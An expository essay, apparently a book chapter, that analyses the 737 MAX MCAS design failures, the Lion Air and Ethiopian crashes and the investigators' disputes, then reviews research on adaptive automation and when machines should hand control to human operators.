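The MAX had a flight control computer on each side, and each received the angle of attack from the vane on its own side. Only one computer controlled MCAS on any flight. Both readings were available on the aircraft, but MCAS did not compare them, so it could not detect that the one it used was false.

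Boeing designed the cockpit displays to make that comparison for the pilots and show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline, had not bought the indicator. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

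Boeing's choice of a single sensor followed from its hazard analysis, which classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". According to KNKT, a failure in this class may have a probability of up to 1 in 100,000. For the next class, "hazardous", the limit is 1 in 10 million, which generally requires two sensors. KNKT made a rough estimate of the actual rate:

250 aircraft × 2,000 hours × 2 sensors = 1,000,000 sensor-hours

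One sensor failure in this time gives a rate of about 1 in a million. That was acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. An estimate from a single failure is very uncertain, but it shows that the classification could determine whether the sensor was reliable enough.

The classification in turn depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed they would respond within three seconds, hold the nose up with the column and then trim away the force. Its simulator tests covered an unwanted movement of 0.6° but not 2.5°, and did not reproduce the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading would set off. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim fully each time.

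Boeing therefore relied on the pilots as the backup for a failed sensor without telling them. It proposed leaving MCAS out of the manual and the training, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that the function worked in the background and that existing procedures would cover a failure.

### The flight of 28 October 2018

The left vane on one of Lion Air's MAX aircraft had caused problems for several days. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced it with a repaired vane that read 21° too high. KNKT concluded that a repair company in Florida had most likely miscalibrated it. A later trial showed that the test required after installation could have detected an error of this size. The engineer said the test had gone well, but the photographs supplied as evidence were not of this aircraft.

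The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. The stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. The captain knew the vane was new and had mentioned it in his briefing. He compared the displays, decided his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were good.

Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to activate. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving without input from the crew. He treated this as a runaway stabiliser, for which there was a memorised procedure, and used the cut-out switches. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach this solution, during which MCAS activated 12 times.

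The crew followed a procedure, but they had to recognise that it applied. A typical runaway stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts, stopping when the pilots trimmed and then starting again. A few minutes after first cutting the power, the captain turned the switches back on. The nose-down trimming resumed almost at once, so he cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Like the first reduction of thrust on United flight 232, turning the switches back on was a small, reversible experiment with a visible result.

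The decision to continue to Jakarta is harder to defend. The captain had interpreted the runaway stabiliser procedure flexibly, but he continued because none of the three checklists he completed included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. According to the handbook, checklists could not cover every situation and captains had to use their judgement. Boeing's records from 2001 to 2018 contained 27 cases of a stick shaker activating on a 737. The crew returned in 18 of them, diverted in three and continued in only five, including this one. KNKT called the decision "highly unusual" given the runaway stabiliser.

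### How a successful rescue hid the fault

After landing, the crew returned the cut-out switches to normal. The captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light for the elevator feel system had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, which he thought the airspeed problem had caused, or the use of the cut-out switches.

An engineer in Jakarta responded to the logged faults by flushing the left air-pressure sensing modules and cleaning an electrical connector. The systems then passed their tests, and the engineer released the aircraft at 02:30. The instructions for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes required a visual inspection of the vanes but not a check of their angle readings. The instructions for an AOA DISAGREE message required this check, but the message could not appear on this aircraft.

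The captain also filed an electronic safety report and sent the same text to the duty manager, who was in Saudi Arabia. The captain wrote that the speed trim system, of which MCAS was a part, was "running to the wrong direction", but did not mention that the stick shaker had activated or that the crew had cut off the electric trim. The duty manager did not consider the report urgent. The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 08:30, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

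KNKT's list of contributing factors, as reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, includes the missing log entries because they made it harder for both the engineers and the next crew to act correctly. An entry about a continuous stall warning and a runaway stabiliser would have been much harder to treat as routine, though it might still not have helped. The engineer might have fixed the reported symptoms without testing the vane, and the cockpit recording of the next crew's preparations contains no discussion of the faults that were logged.

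The crew had made up for an undependable system, as Besnard and Baxter describe, but had also removed evidence of the fault. The aircraft arrived at its destination with its switches in their normal positions, so engineers had less to explain than if the crew had turned back or left a switch in an unusual position. The captain reported what the displays had shown but not what the crew had done to keep control, which was the best clue to how serious the fault was. To learn from such rescues, an airline has to ask what the crew did as well as what failed.

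### Lion Air flight 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta at 06:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed again. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not carry them out, and then took some time to find the checklist.

MCAS first activated when the crew retracted the flaps. They extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS for about two and a half minutes. They then retracted them without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. The crew could not have learned from their manuals that the flaps affected MCAS.

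Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. Meanwhile, the first officer read out the checklist for unreliable airspeed. One step required the aircraft to be in trim and stable, so the crew could not complete it while MCAS was active. Air traffic control added to the crew's workload by repeatedly assigning new headings.

The captain then asked the first officer to take control but did not tell him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer pulled hard on the column and used the thumb switches only briefly. With each activation the stabiliser moved further nose-down, and the force on the column rose to 103 pounds. The aircraft hit the sea just over a minute after the captain asked him to take over.

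The handover that failed here was from the captain to the first officer. The captain had kept the aircraft level by trimming, but he did not tell the first officer this when he handed over control. KNKT could not determine whether he said nothing because he did not realise how much he was trimming, because of the workload, or because he assumed the first officer would notice for himself. It also noted the first officer's record of difficulty with manual flying. Airline procedures did not require a pilot handing over control to describe how the aircraft was behaving.

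### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading caused unwanted nose-down trim. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a MAX, took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Soon after, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5° while the right one showed 15.3°, according to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings. The left stick shaker started and continued until near the end of the flight.

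MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down twice. The crew trimmed part of the way back and then used the cut-out switches, so a third MCAS command had no effect. But the stabiliser was still well nose-down and the engines at take-off thrust. The aircraft accelerated beyond its maximum operating speed while both pilots pulled on their columns.

They now needed the manual wheel, but the first officer could not turn it. Air pressing on the stabiliser resists its movement, and the load grows with speed. Pulling back on the column adds to this load because the raised elevators push the tail down. The pilots could have reduced the load by relaxing their pull, but the nose would have dropped, and they were close to the ground.

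Shortly before the crash, the flight recorder captured two brief nose-up movements in response to the thumb switches, so the electric power must have been back on. About five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

The procedure called for leaving the power off, so the Ethiopian crew departed from it by restoring power, which was understandable when the alternative did not work. The Lion Air captain had done the same thing in October and reversed it as soon as the trimming resumed. The Ethiopian crew had almost no height, a heavily mistrimmed aircraft and no time to reverse the step. They might have recovered if they had held the thumb switches until the load was gone and then cut the power again, but they would have needed to know that they had five seconds between releasing the switches and the next activation.

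### The dispute over the crew's actions

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the accident to the aircraft. Its statement of probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, begins with "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS".

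American and French investigators objected. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report. It agreed that MCAS was a cause but wanted the report to add that the crew had neither trimmed enough with the thumb switches nor managed the thrust. The NTSB (2023) later raised concerns about several findings and repeated that the report had paid too little attention to human performance. The Ethiopian bureau attributed the vane's failure to an electrical defect, while the NTSB attributed it to an impact, probably with a bird.

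France's BEA, which had assisted the Ethiopian investigation, also responded in *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023). It wanted the findings to cover the crew's use of trim and thrust, as well as their actions before MCAS first activated, including attempts to engage the autopilot during a stall warning.

These positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. Lower thrust and more electric trim before the cut-out would probably have kept the aircraft controllable. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had told pilots in a bulletin that they could use the thumb switches to reduce the force on the control column before cutting power to the electric trim. The NTSB was therefore right that the crew's actions belonged in the analysis. But the aircraft's safety case required ordinary crews to get this right within seconds, with a stall warning shaking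 the column and instruments giving conflicting readings.

Three crews faced a false activation of MCAS in service, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. KNKT found that the pilots on both Lion Air flights first pulled on the column and did not consistently trim away the force. On flight 610, the captain took ten seconds to start using electric trim. The Ethiopian crew knew of the problem and the procedure, but still left much of the nose-down trim in place. Three crews are a small sample, but their responses are better evidence of how pilots behave than Boeing's assumption.

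### The redesign as a planned reversion

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. In November 2020, the FAA allowed it to fly again with new software, revised procedures and simulator training that covered MCAS.

| | Original MCAS | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One vane | Both vanes, compared with each other |
| Disagreement | No effect | If the vanes differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps up, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight |
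| Repetition | Again five seconds after the pilots trimmed, while the reading stayed high | Once for each period of high angle of attack |
| Authority | Up to 2.5° each time, with no limit on the total | Never more than the pilots can counter with the column alone |
| AOA DISAGREE message | Only with the optional indicator | On every aircraft |

The new software compares the vanes and is designed to switch MCAS off when they disagree. The computers cannot identify the faulty vane, but they do not need to, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS and loses only some help with its handling near a stall. The errors on the two accident flights were about 21° and 59°, so the new software would have switched MCAS off on both.

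Pilots can also take over easily after this reversion, because MCAS switches off before a false reading can make it move the stabiliser, leaving the aircraft in the trim they chose. A light indicates that the speed trim system has failed, and the pilots do not have to respond within seconds. The crew of the XL Airways A320, by contrast, lost the automatic trim after it had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up.

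The other two limits cover failures that the comparison misses. It would not detect a single error of less than 5.5°, or two vanes that were wrong by similar amounts, like the frozen pair on Lufthansa flight 1829 that passed that aircraft's own check. If such an error triggered MCAS, the system would act only once, and the pilots could still hold the nose up. The two flight control computers also check each other's trim commands in case one malfunctions.

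### What the redesign leaves to the crew

The redesign corrected how MCAS used a false angle of attack, but other systems use the same vanes. On the Lion Air aircraft, KNKT also traced the stick shaker and the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes to the faulty vane. A faulty vane can still cause all of these at take-off on the redesigned aircraft. The crew then have to work out which instruments to trust, but they no longer have to fight the trim at the same time.

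The stabiliser can also run away for reasons unrelated to MCAS, such as an electrical fault in the trim system. The crew still have to recognise the problem, trim with the thumb switches if they work, and use the cut-out switches. After that, they depend on the same manual wheel that the Ethiopian crew could not turn. According to the revised checklist, a lower speed reduces the load on the wheel, and both pilots can turn it together. This advice is useful, but following it takes time and height.

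A false stick shaker warning is a smaller problem but can last for hours. KNKT describes an earlier 737 flight on which the crew pulled a circuit breaker about 40 minutes after take-off to silence the stick shaker and let the stall warning on the other side work normally. When European and Canadian regulators cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, they approved a procedure for pulling the breaker. The FAA did not, so a crew flying under its rules would be departing from procedure by doing the same.

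A December 2022 US law goes further, requiring every MAX to have a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings, and an enhanced angle-of-attack system that checks the vanes against a value calculated from other measurements. Airlines have three years to comply after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version. The FAA had not certified it by the end of 2025.

The calculated value could help with two faults that the 2020 software handles poorly. When the vanes disagree, it can indicate which one is wrong, so the aircraft need not lose every function that depends on them. When both vanes are wrong in the same way, it provides another source that is unlikely to be affected similarly by ice or a repair error. This second benefit depends on how the software weighs the three values, because a simple majority vote would reject the calculated value and keep the two faulty vane readings.

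## When a machine should hand over: a take-off model and laboratory experiments

Boeing counted on 737 MAX pilots to correct a false MCAS activation within seconds, and three crews did not respond as it had assumed. Whether a designer should rely on people this way depends on how long they need to respond, how much time they have, and how much worse the machine would do alone. Engineers have roughly estimated these quantities, and psychologists have measured some of them in experiments.

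*Adaptive Automation* (2003), by Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, presents a detailed model of an engine failure during take-off. Inagaki uses it to argue that the authority to decide should pass between pilot and computer as the aircraft accelerates. This partly contradicts the hope that people will step in when automation fails, because in the last moments he may want the computer to take over from the pilot.

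### An engine failure on the runway

Every take-off has a decision speed, called V1, which depends on the runway, the aircraft's weight and its ability to lift off with a failed engine. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, the pilot should abandon the take-off; otherwise the pilot should continue, climb away and make an emergency landing.

An earlier paper by Inagaki, in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), explains V1. Roughly, it is the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to stop and still stay on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which an aircraft with a failed engine can continue the take-off and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. A pilot who is stopping should already be pulling the throttles back by V1, so deciding to stop at that speed is too late.

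The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and act. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

According to Inagaki's paper, crews abandon about one take-off in 3,000, and one in 1,000 of these ends in an overrun accident or incident, or about one in 3 million take-offs. In 58 per cent of the overruns, the crew had abandoned the take-off above V1. Continuing, or using the correct stopping technique, could have prevented 80 per cent of the accidents. The figures show that pilots sometimes stop when they should continue, but they leave out crews who wrongly continued, so they don't measure how often pilots decide correctly.

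### How the best decision-maker changes with speed

Inagaki's model starts when an alert sounds. It compares the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer does. An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

In the model, the sensor can give false alerts, and the pilot can mistake a true alert for a false one, or the reverse. The pilot also needs time to recognise the alert, analyse it and act. Sometimes the pilot cannot tell whether the alert is true, and must either trust it and treat the engine as failed, or distrust it and treat the engine as working. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation.

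A pilot's delay matters more when the aircraft is close to V1. Suppose that V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains 4 knots every second and the pilot needs two seconds to act. If the alert sounds at 100 knots, the pilot begins to stop at 108 knots, with plenty of runway left. The delay does little harm and gives the pilot a chance to spot a false alert. If the alert sounds at 137 knots, stopping is still the correct decision, but the pilot does not begin until 145 knots, when it is dangerous. A computer that needed a quarter of a second would begin at 138 knots, still below V1.

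Inagaki reaches the following conclusions.

| Speed when the alert sounds | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Closer to V1 | Pilot or computer, depending on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | The computer, if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed |

In a 2000 paper, Inagaki presents this as a proof that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The proof depends on the model's assumptions. A computer with an unreliable sensor could abandon many safe take-offs at high speed, so an airline would need to know the rate of false alerts before giving the computer this authority.

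### Acting without consent

Near V1, the computer cannot usefully ask the pilot for permission, because assessing the request would take about as long as making the decision. Inagaki cites William Rouse, an engineer and early researcher in this field, who argued more generally that people who have time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

The computer therefore has to work at level 6 or above on the ten-level scale, where it acts unless the person vetoes in time, or acts without offering a veto. This conflicts with the principle of human-centred automation that a person must always have final authority over the machine.

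In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) proposes a compromise in which a machine may take an emergency action without being ordered to at the time, if the operator approved such actions beforehand. He also adds a level 6.5, at which the computer tells the person what it will do and then immediately does it. The announcement should prevent surprise, but the person cannot veto the action.

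Pilots can approve in advance only actions that somebody has described to them, in situations that somebody has thought of. The first MAX pilots could not have approved MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

The case for automatic action is clearer in combat aircraft. Inagaki describes a system that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but it takes control and pulls up itself if the pilot does not respond. A pilot who does not respond may be unconscious or distracted, and would almost certainly die if the computer did not act.

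Inagaki makes a similar argument about an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded promptly to a ground-proximity warning by pulling up and applying full thrust, but they had extended the speed brakes to descend faster and forgot to retract them. He argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, because it is "almost impossible to imagine" a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

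This is persuasive for Cali, where the automatic action would have served the pilots' latest intention. It is less safe as a general rule, because the automation may act in situations its designers did not imagine. A pilot should at least be able to extend the speed brakes again.

The take-off computer and the ground-collision system also have an advantage that most automation lacks in an unforeseen situation, because their designers knew which event should trigger the change. Inagaki calls this a critical-event strategy and considers it the simplest kind of adaptive automation to build, as long as designers can define and detect the event. Designers can't define an event that nobody has foreseen, so the software can only detect indirect signs of it, such as the disagreement between vanes that switches off the redesigned MCAS.

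### Alerts that name the action

Designers could also leave the decision with the pilot and make it easier. The pilot has to interpret an alert that reads "Engine failure", since it means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found that an alert reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than this kind of alert.

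But an instruction can go out of date within a second. "Abort" may be right when it appears but wrong by the time the pilot has moved the throttles. Inagaki and his colleagues call this time-fragility and suggest that it may affect people's trust in the automation and confidence in themselves. They proposed a display that shows how long the advice will stay valid.

In other experiments, the same three researchers found that decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer. *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision during take-off* describes a different kind of aid, which helps pilots judge whether the aircraft is accelerating and slowing as it should. The aid gave promising results in a full-flight simulator.

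These findings support the idea that a warning on XL Airways flight 888T should have named the most urgent consequence of the reversion. However, during take-off there are only two choices, and the computer can pick one by comparing the speed with V1. In a situation the design does not cover, the computer often has no correct instruction to give. It could still report facts, such as the trim position, and let the crew decide what to do.

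### Comparing a person with a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures*, give a more general method for choosing between a person and a machine. It applies to the task of detecting a failure. In a simplified form that leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, the calculation is:

Expected loss = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the probability of a failure, m the probability of missing it and M the loss from a miss. The probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong is f, and the loss from a false alarm is F. The designer works out the expected loss for the person and for the machine, and chooses whichever has the lower one. If failures are rare, 1 − p is close to one, so false alarms can add more to the expected loss than misses do, even if each false alarm causes a much smaller loss.

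The same reasoning can help decide whether a machine should hand over control. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is outside the design. The machine makes an error in 2 per cent of ordinary situations and 60 per cent of outside ones. A detector catches 90 per cent of the outside situations, but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the ordinary ones. If the machine never hands over, the expected number of errors per situation is:

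0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.60 = 0.0206

If the machine hands over at every alarm, the result depends on how often the person makes an error. Suppose the person makes an error 30 per cent of the time at short notice and 5 per cent of the time with more notice.

| What happens | Calculation (h is the person's error rate) | Short notice, h = 0.30 | More time, h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation, machine keeps control | 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.02 | 0.01978 | 0.01978 |
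| Ordinary situation, false alarm, person takes over | 0.999 × 0.01 × h | 0.00300 | 0.00050 |
| Outside situation, person takes over | 0.001 × 0.90 × h | 0.00027 | 0.00005 |
| Outside situation missed, machine keeps control | 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.60 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| **Total** | | **0.0231** | **0.0204** |

If every error is equally serious, handing over at short notice is worse than never handing over, even though the person is twice as reliable as the machine in outside situations. Handing over with more notice is slightly better than never handing over.

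False alarms explain most of this. In 100,000 situations, the machine hands over 90 times for a good reason and 999 times without one. At short notice, the justified handovers prevent 27 errors, but the unnecessary ones add about 280, because a hurried person replaces a machine that was doing well. With more time, the justified handovers prevent about 50 errors and the unnecessary ones add about 30.

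Now suppose that an error in an outside situation costs 100 times more than an ordinary one. The expected losses become:

- Never handing over: 0.01998 + 100 × 0.00060 = 0.0800
- Handing over at short notice: 0.01978 + 0.00300 + 100 × (0.00027 + 0.00006) = 0.0558
- Handing over with more time: 0.01978 + 0.00050 + 100 × (0.000045 + 0.00006) = 0.0308

Even a hurried handover is now worthwhile, and extra time cuts the remaining loss by almost half. With these error rates, the short-notice handover becomes the better choice once an outside error causes a little more than ten times as much loss as an ordinary one. If all errors caused the same loss, the short-notice handover would be the better choice only if the designer could get the person's error rate below about 7 per cent, or get the detector to raise a false alarm in slightly less than one ordinary situation in 1,000 without missing any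 more outside ones.

The example favours handovers by assuming a detector that recognises 90 per cent of the situations its designers did not foresee. Such a detector would be remarkable, and its designers could hardly measure that figure in advance. The example also assumes that the person has the same error rate in ordinary and unforeseen situations. People would probably make fewer errors than assumed in ordinary situations, which favours handing over, and more in unforeseen ones, which counts against it.

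### Error rates that depend on the machine

Calculations like this treat the person's error rate as a fixed number. Hollnagel and Dekker question the approach behind such calculations. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of the tasks that people did better and those that machines did better. One of the human strengths on the list was the ability to improvise and use flexible procedures, so the hope that people will cope when automation cannot dates back to at least 1951.

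Hollnagel and Dekker argue that such comparisons rest on a "substitution principle", the assumption that a designer can replace a person with a machine without side effects. This assumption generally fails if the parts affect each other. A new machine changes what people attend to, what they practise and what they know when they take over. The paper mentions adaptive automation only in passing, but its criticism applies strongly there because adaptive automation repeatedly swaps the person and the machine during the same task.

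Inagaki describes a 1985 accident that shows how much a machine can affect a person's chance of taking over smoothly. One engine of a Boeing 747 failed at 41,000 feet while the autopilot was on. The autopilot lowered the left wing to counter the aircraft's tendency to turn, and the pilots concentrated on the falling airspeed. When the captain finally disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled right and dived. He regained control at 9,500 feet. He would have had a much better chance of a smooth takeover if the autopilot had shown how much it was correcting for the turn.

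Another example is a 1994 test flight at Toulouse, in which an Airbus A330's autopilot calculated how to level off while both engines were working and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute. The crew then reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure, so the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet per minute. The autopilot was in a mode with no pitch limit, and it kept raising the nose to achieve the original climb rate. The captain disconnected it when the nose was more than 31° up, too late to recover.

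A designer can still use an expected-loss calculation, but should not apply a person's error rate from one system to another. The rate has to come from people taking over from the machine in question, in the state it leaves them in. This is a good reason to run experiments that vary the automation.

### Who should start the change

Most early experiments gave participants several simple tasks at once, such as keeping a moving marker on target, watching gauges and managing a fuel supply. The researchers automated one task for part of the time and compared different ways of switching the automation on.

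Inagaki reviews several of these studies, and their results differ. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to automate the tracking task. Hilburn and colleagues (1993) found a slight disadvantage when the computer chose. But Harris and colleagues (1994) found that leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial when workload changed suddenly or unexpectedly. In another of their studies, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on when they were supposed to.

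The last two results favour automatic switching in an emergency, but they concern switching automation on to help an overloaded person, whereas a reversion gives that person more work. If a computer detects that a sensor is failing while the pilot is overloaded, the failing sensor is a reason to hand over control, but the pilot's workload is a reason not to.

Measuring how much work a person can take on is also difficult. Jorna's paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume describes simulated air traffic control. With more automation, the controllers' heart rates and pupils indicated that they were working less hard, and they responded faster when aircraft failed to acknowledge a message. Yet they rated their own workload as higher. Adaptive automation based on pupil size would have given these controllers more to do, while automation based on their own ratings would have given them less.

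Performance is no better as a trigger, because it usually declines only after the person needs help. Inagaki mentions an experiment by Kaber and Riley (1999) that used an early sign. When participants began to do worse on a secondary task, the computer helped them with the main one, which was beneficial.

There may not even be a single best level of automation for one task. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated the response to a broken steam generator tube in a nuclear power station, using a computer model of the operator and varying how reliable the operator and the automation were. Level 6, which gives the operator a limited time to veto an action, had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, which has no veto, produced the lowest workload. A designer would have to decide whether completion time or workload matters more in that emergency.

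People may also refuse to accept a machine that changes its own level. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) considers such automation necessary for safety, but says it is not obvious that people will accept it. In *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks* (Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, 2000), participants ran a simulated heating plant and dealt with faults under time pressure, helped by automation that sometimes made the wrong diagnosis. Their trust declined substantially when the automation was less than about 90 per cent reliable. The detector in the invented example would do badly by this standard, since more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

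### Short spells of manual control

Some handovers could be useful even when nothing is wrong. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short period of manual control makes people better at noticing failures later.

Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system handled the engine gauges. The automation occasionally failed to respond to a fault, and participants had to notice these failures. One group took over the gauges for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The control groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

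All groups were poor at detecting automation failures during the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual control, both groups with a handover detected significantly more failures than before, even though the gauges were automatic again.

This result supports Bainbridge's warning about lost practice and suggests an inexpensive remedy. An airline could improve pilots' response to a real handover, without relying on a detector, by scheduling periods of manual flying when the workload is low. But the participants only had to notice that a familiar system had failed. The experiment did not test whether they would understand an unfamiliar failure or find a new way to deal with it.

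Handovers can also be too frequent. Inagaki reports that Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Other researchers found benefits as well as costs, and one study found no costs.

Scerbo and Mouloua include an extreme case, an experiment in which Eischeid, Scerbo and Freeman used brain activity to control the automation. In it, 24 students tried to keep a marker on target. A computer calculated each student's engagement from the strength of different brain waves and changed the mode accordingly. Depending on the mode, the student controlled both directions of movement, shared them with the computer, or left both to it.

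The system changed modes more than 50 times in each condition on average. The shared mode, which the researchers particularly wanted to study, lasted only about half as long as the others, too short for a valid assessment. They suggested widening the range of brain activity that would keep the system in shared mode. Thermostats avoid the same problem by letting the room get slightly too warm or too cold before the heating switches. An automated system that hands control back and forth needs a similar margin, or a minimum time between changes.

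### How much automation people should have before a failure

A person's response to a failure may also depend on how much the machine was doing beforehand. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested this with 30 university students in 1997. The students earned rewards for eliminating coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

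The researchers divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned these functions to the student, the computer or both, in ten combinations from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student completed four 10-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work manually for a minute each time.

The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with carrying out their decisions. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together. They let the most boxes reach the centre when they had no automation. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, which summarises this line of research, adds that higher levels of automation made people less able to perform during failures and to recover from them.

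In *The Effects of Level of Automation and Adaptive Automation on Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload in a Dynamic Control Task* (2004), the same two researchers combined different levels of automation with changes over time. Participants also monitored a gauge as a secondary task. Low-level automation again gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, but did not improve performance or reduce workload.

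Participants monitored the gauge better when automation ran for a larger share of the time. But combining the level of automation and the schedule that otherwise worked best did not give the best performance. A designer therefore cannot choose a level from one study and a schedule from another and expect the benefits of both.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened performance and situation awareness when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when automation helped choose an action as well as analyse information.

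If this pattern holds generally, a designer who expects unforeseen situations should automate the first two of the four functions, acquiring and analysing information, and be more cautious about automating decisions. The National Research Council gave similar advice for air traffic control. This approach would not have helped on the two Airbus flights with frozen vanes, where the fault began with incorrect information.

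A recent experiment agrees with the meta-analysis. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave participants a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid for detecting conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would come too close together. Sometimes the automation failed to resolve a conflict and the participant had to do it, and people who had worked with less automation resolved these conflicts faster.

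*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared manual control with several levels of autonomy in an experiment on finding targets. Participants correctly identified significantly fewer targets under manual control than when the system asked for their consent or gave them a chance to veto. A system that stays at a low level of automation in case something unforeseen happens would therefore perform worse even in routine operation. Avoiding this loss is the main advantage of changing the level only when necessary, if the change comes early enough.

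### The challenge from realistic control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that levels of automation predict much in complex work, tested the lumberjack effect under more realistic conditions, with trained operators in a nuclear control-room simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that they did not find the expected trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance after a failure.

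Wickens and three colleagues replied the same year. They argued that the experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness poorly and might have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the trade-off.

The reply gives good reasons not to treat the control-room result as a refutation, but it does not establish that the trade-off exists in control rooms. The meta-analysis draws on simpler tasks, and people who recently learned a task differ from professional operators, whose years of knowledge, colleagues and procedures might protect them from the worst effects of a sudden handover. Control-room studies are more realistic than laboratory studies, but they can rarely recruit enough crews to detect an effect.

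Designers might also avoid an abrupt handover. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose a system in which person and machine work in parallel at different levels. For example, the person might set goals while the machine makes plans. As the machine's autonomy declines, it consults the person and presents information in a suitable form, so the person would already be involved when the machine could no longer cope. The proposal is a design concept, and its effect on real takeovers remains uncertain. The machine would also have to detect its own decline early, as in every planned reversion.

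### Experiments without a procedure to break

These experiments provide much less evidence about deviations than about handovers. A student eliminating coloured boxes has no manual to depart from. Participants who watch gauges or track a marker can vary in speed and accuracy, but they cannot find a solution that the researchers did not build into the program.

The take-off experiments involved a rule, but they tested whether people would choose correctly between stopping and continuing. Near V1, there is also no time to invent a third option. The control-room experiment was much closer to real work, but it was designed to compare levels of automation rather than good and bad departures from procedure.

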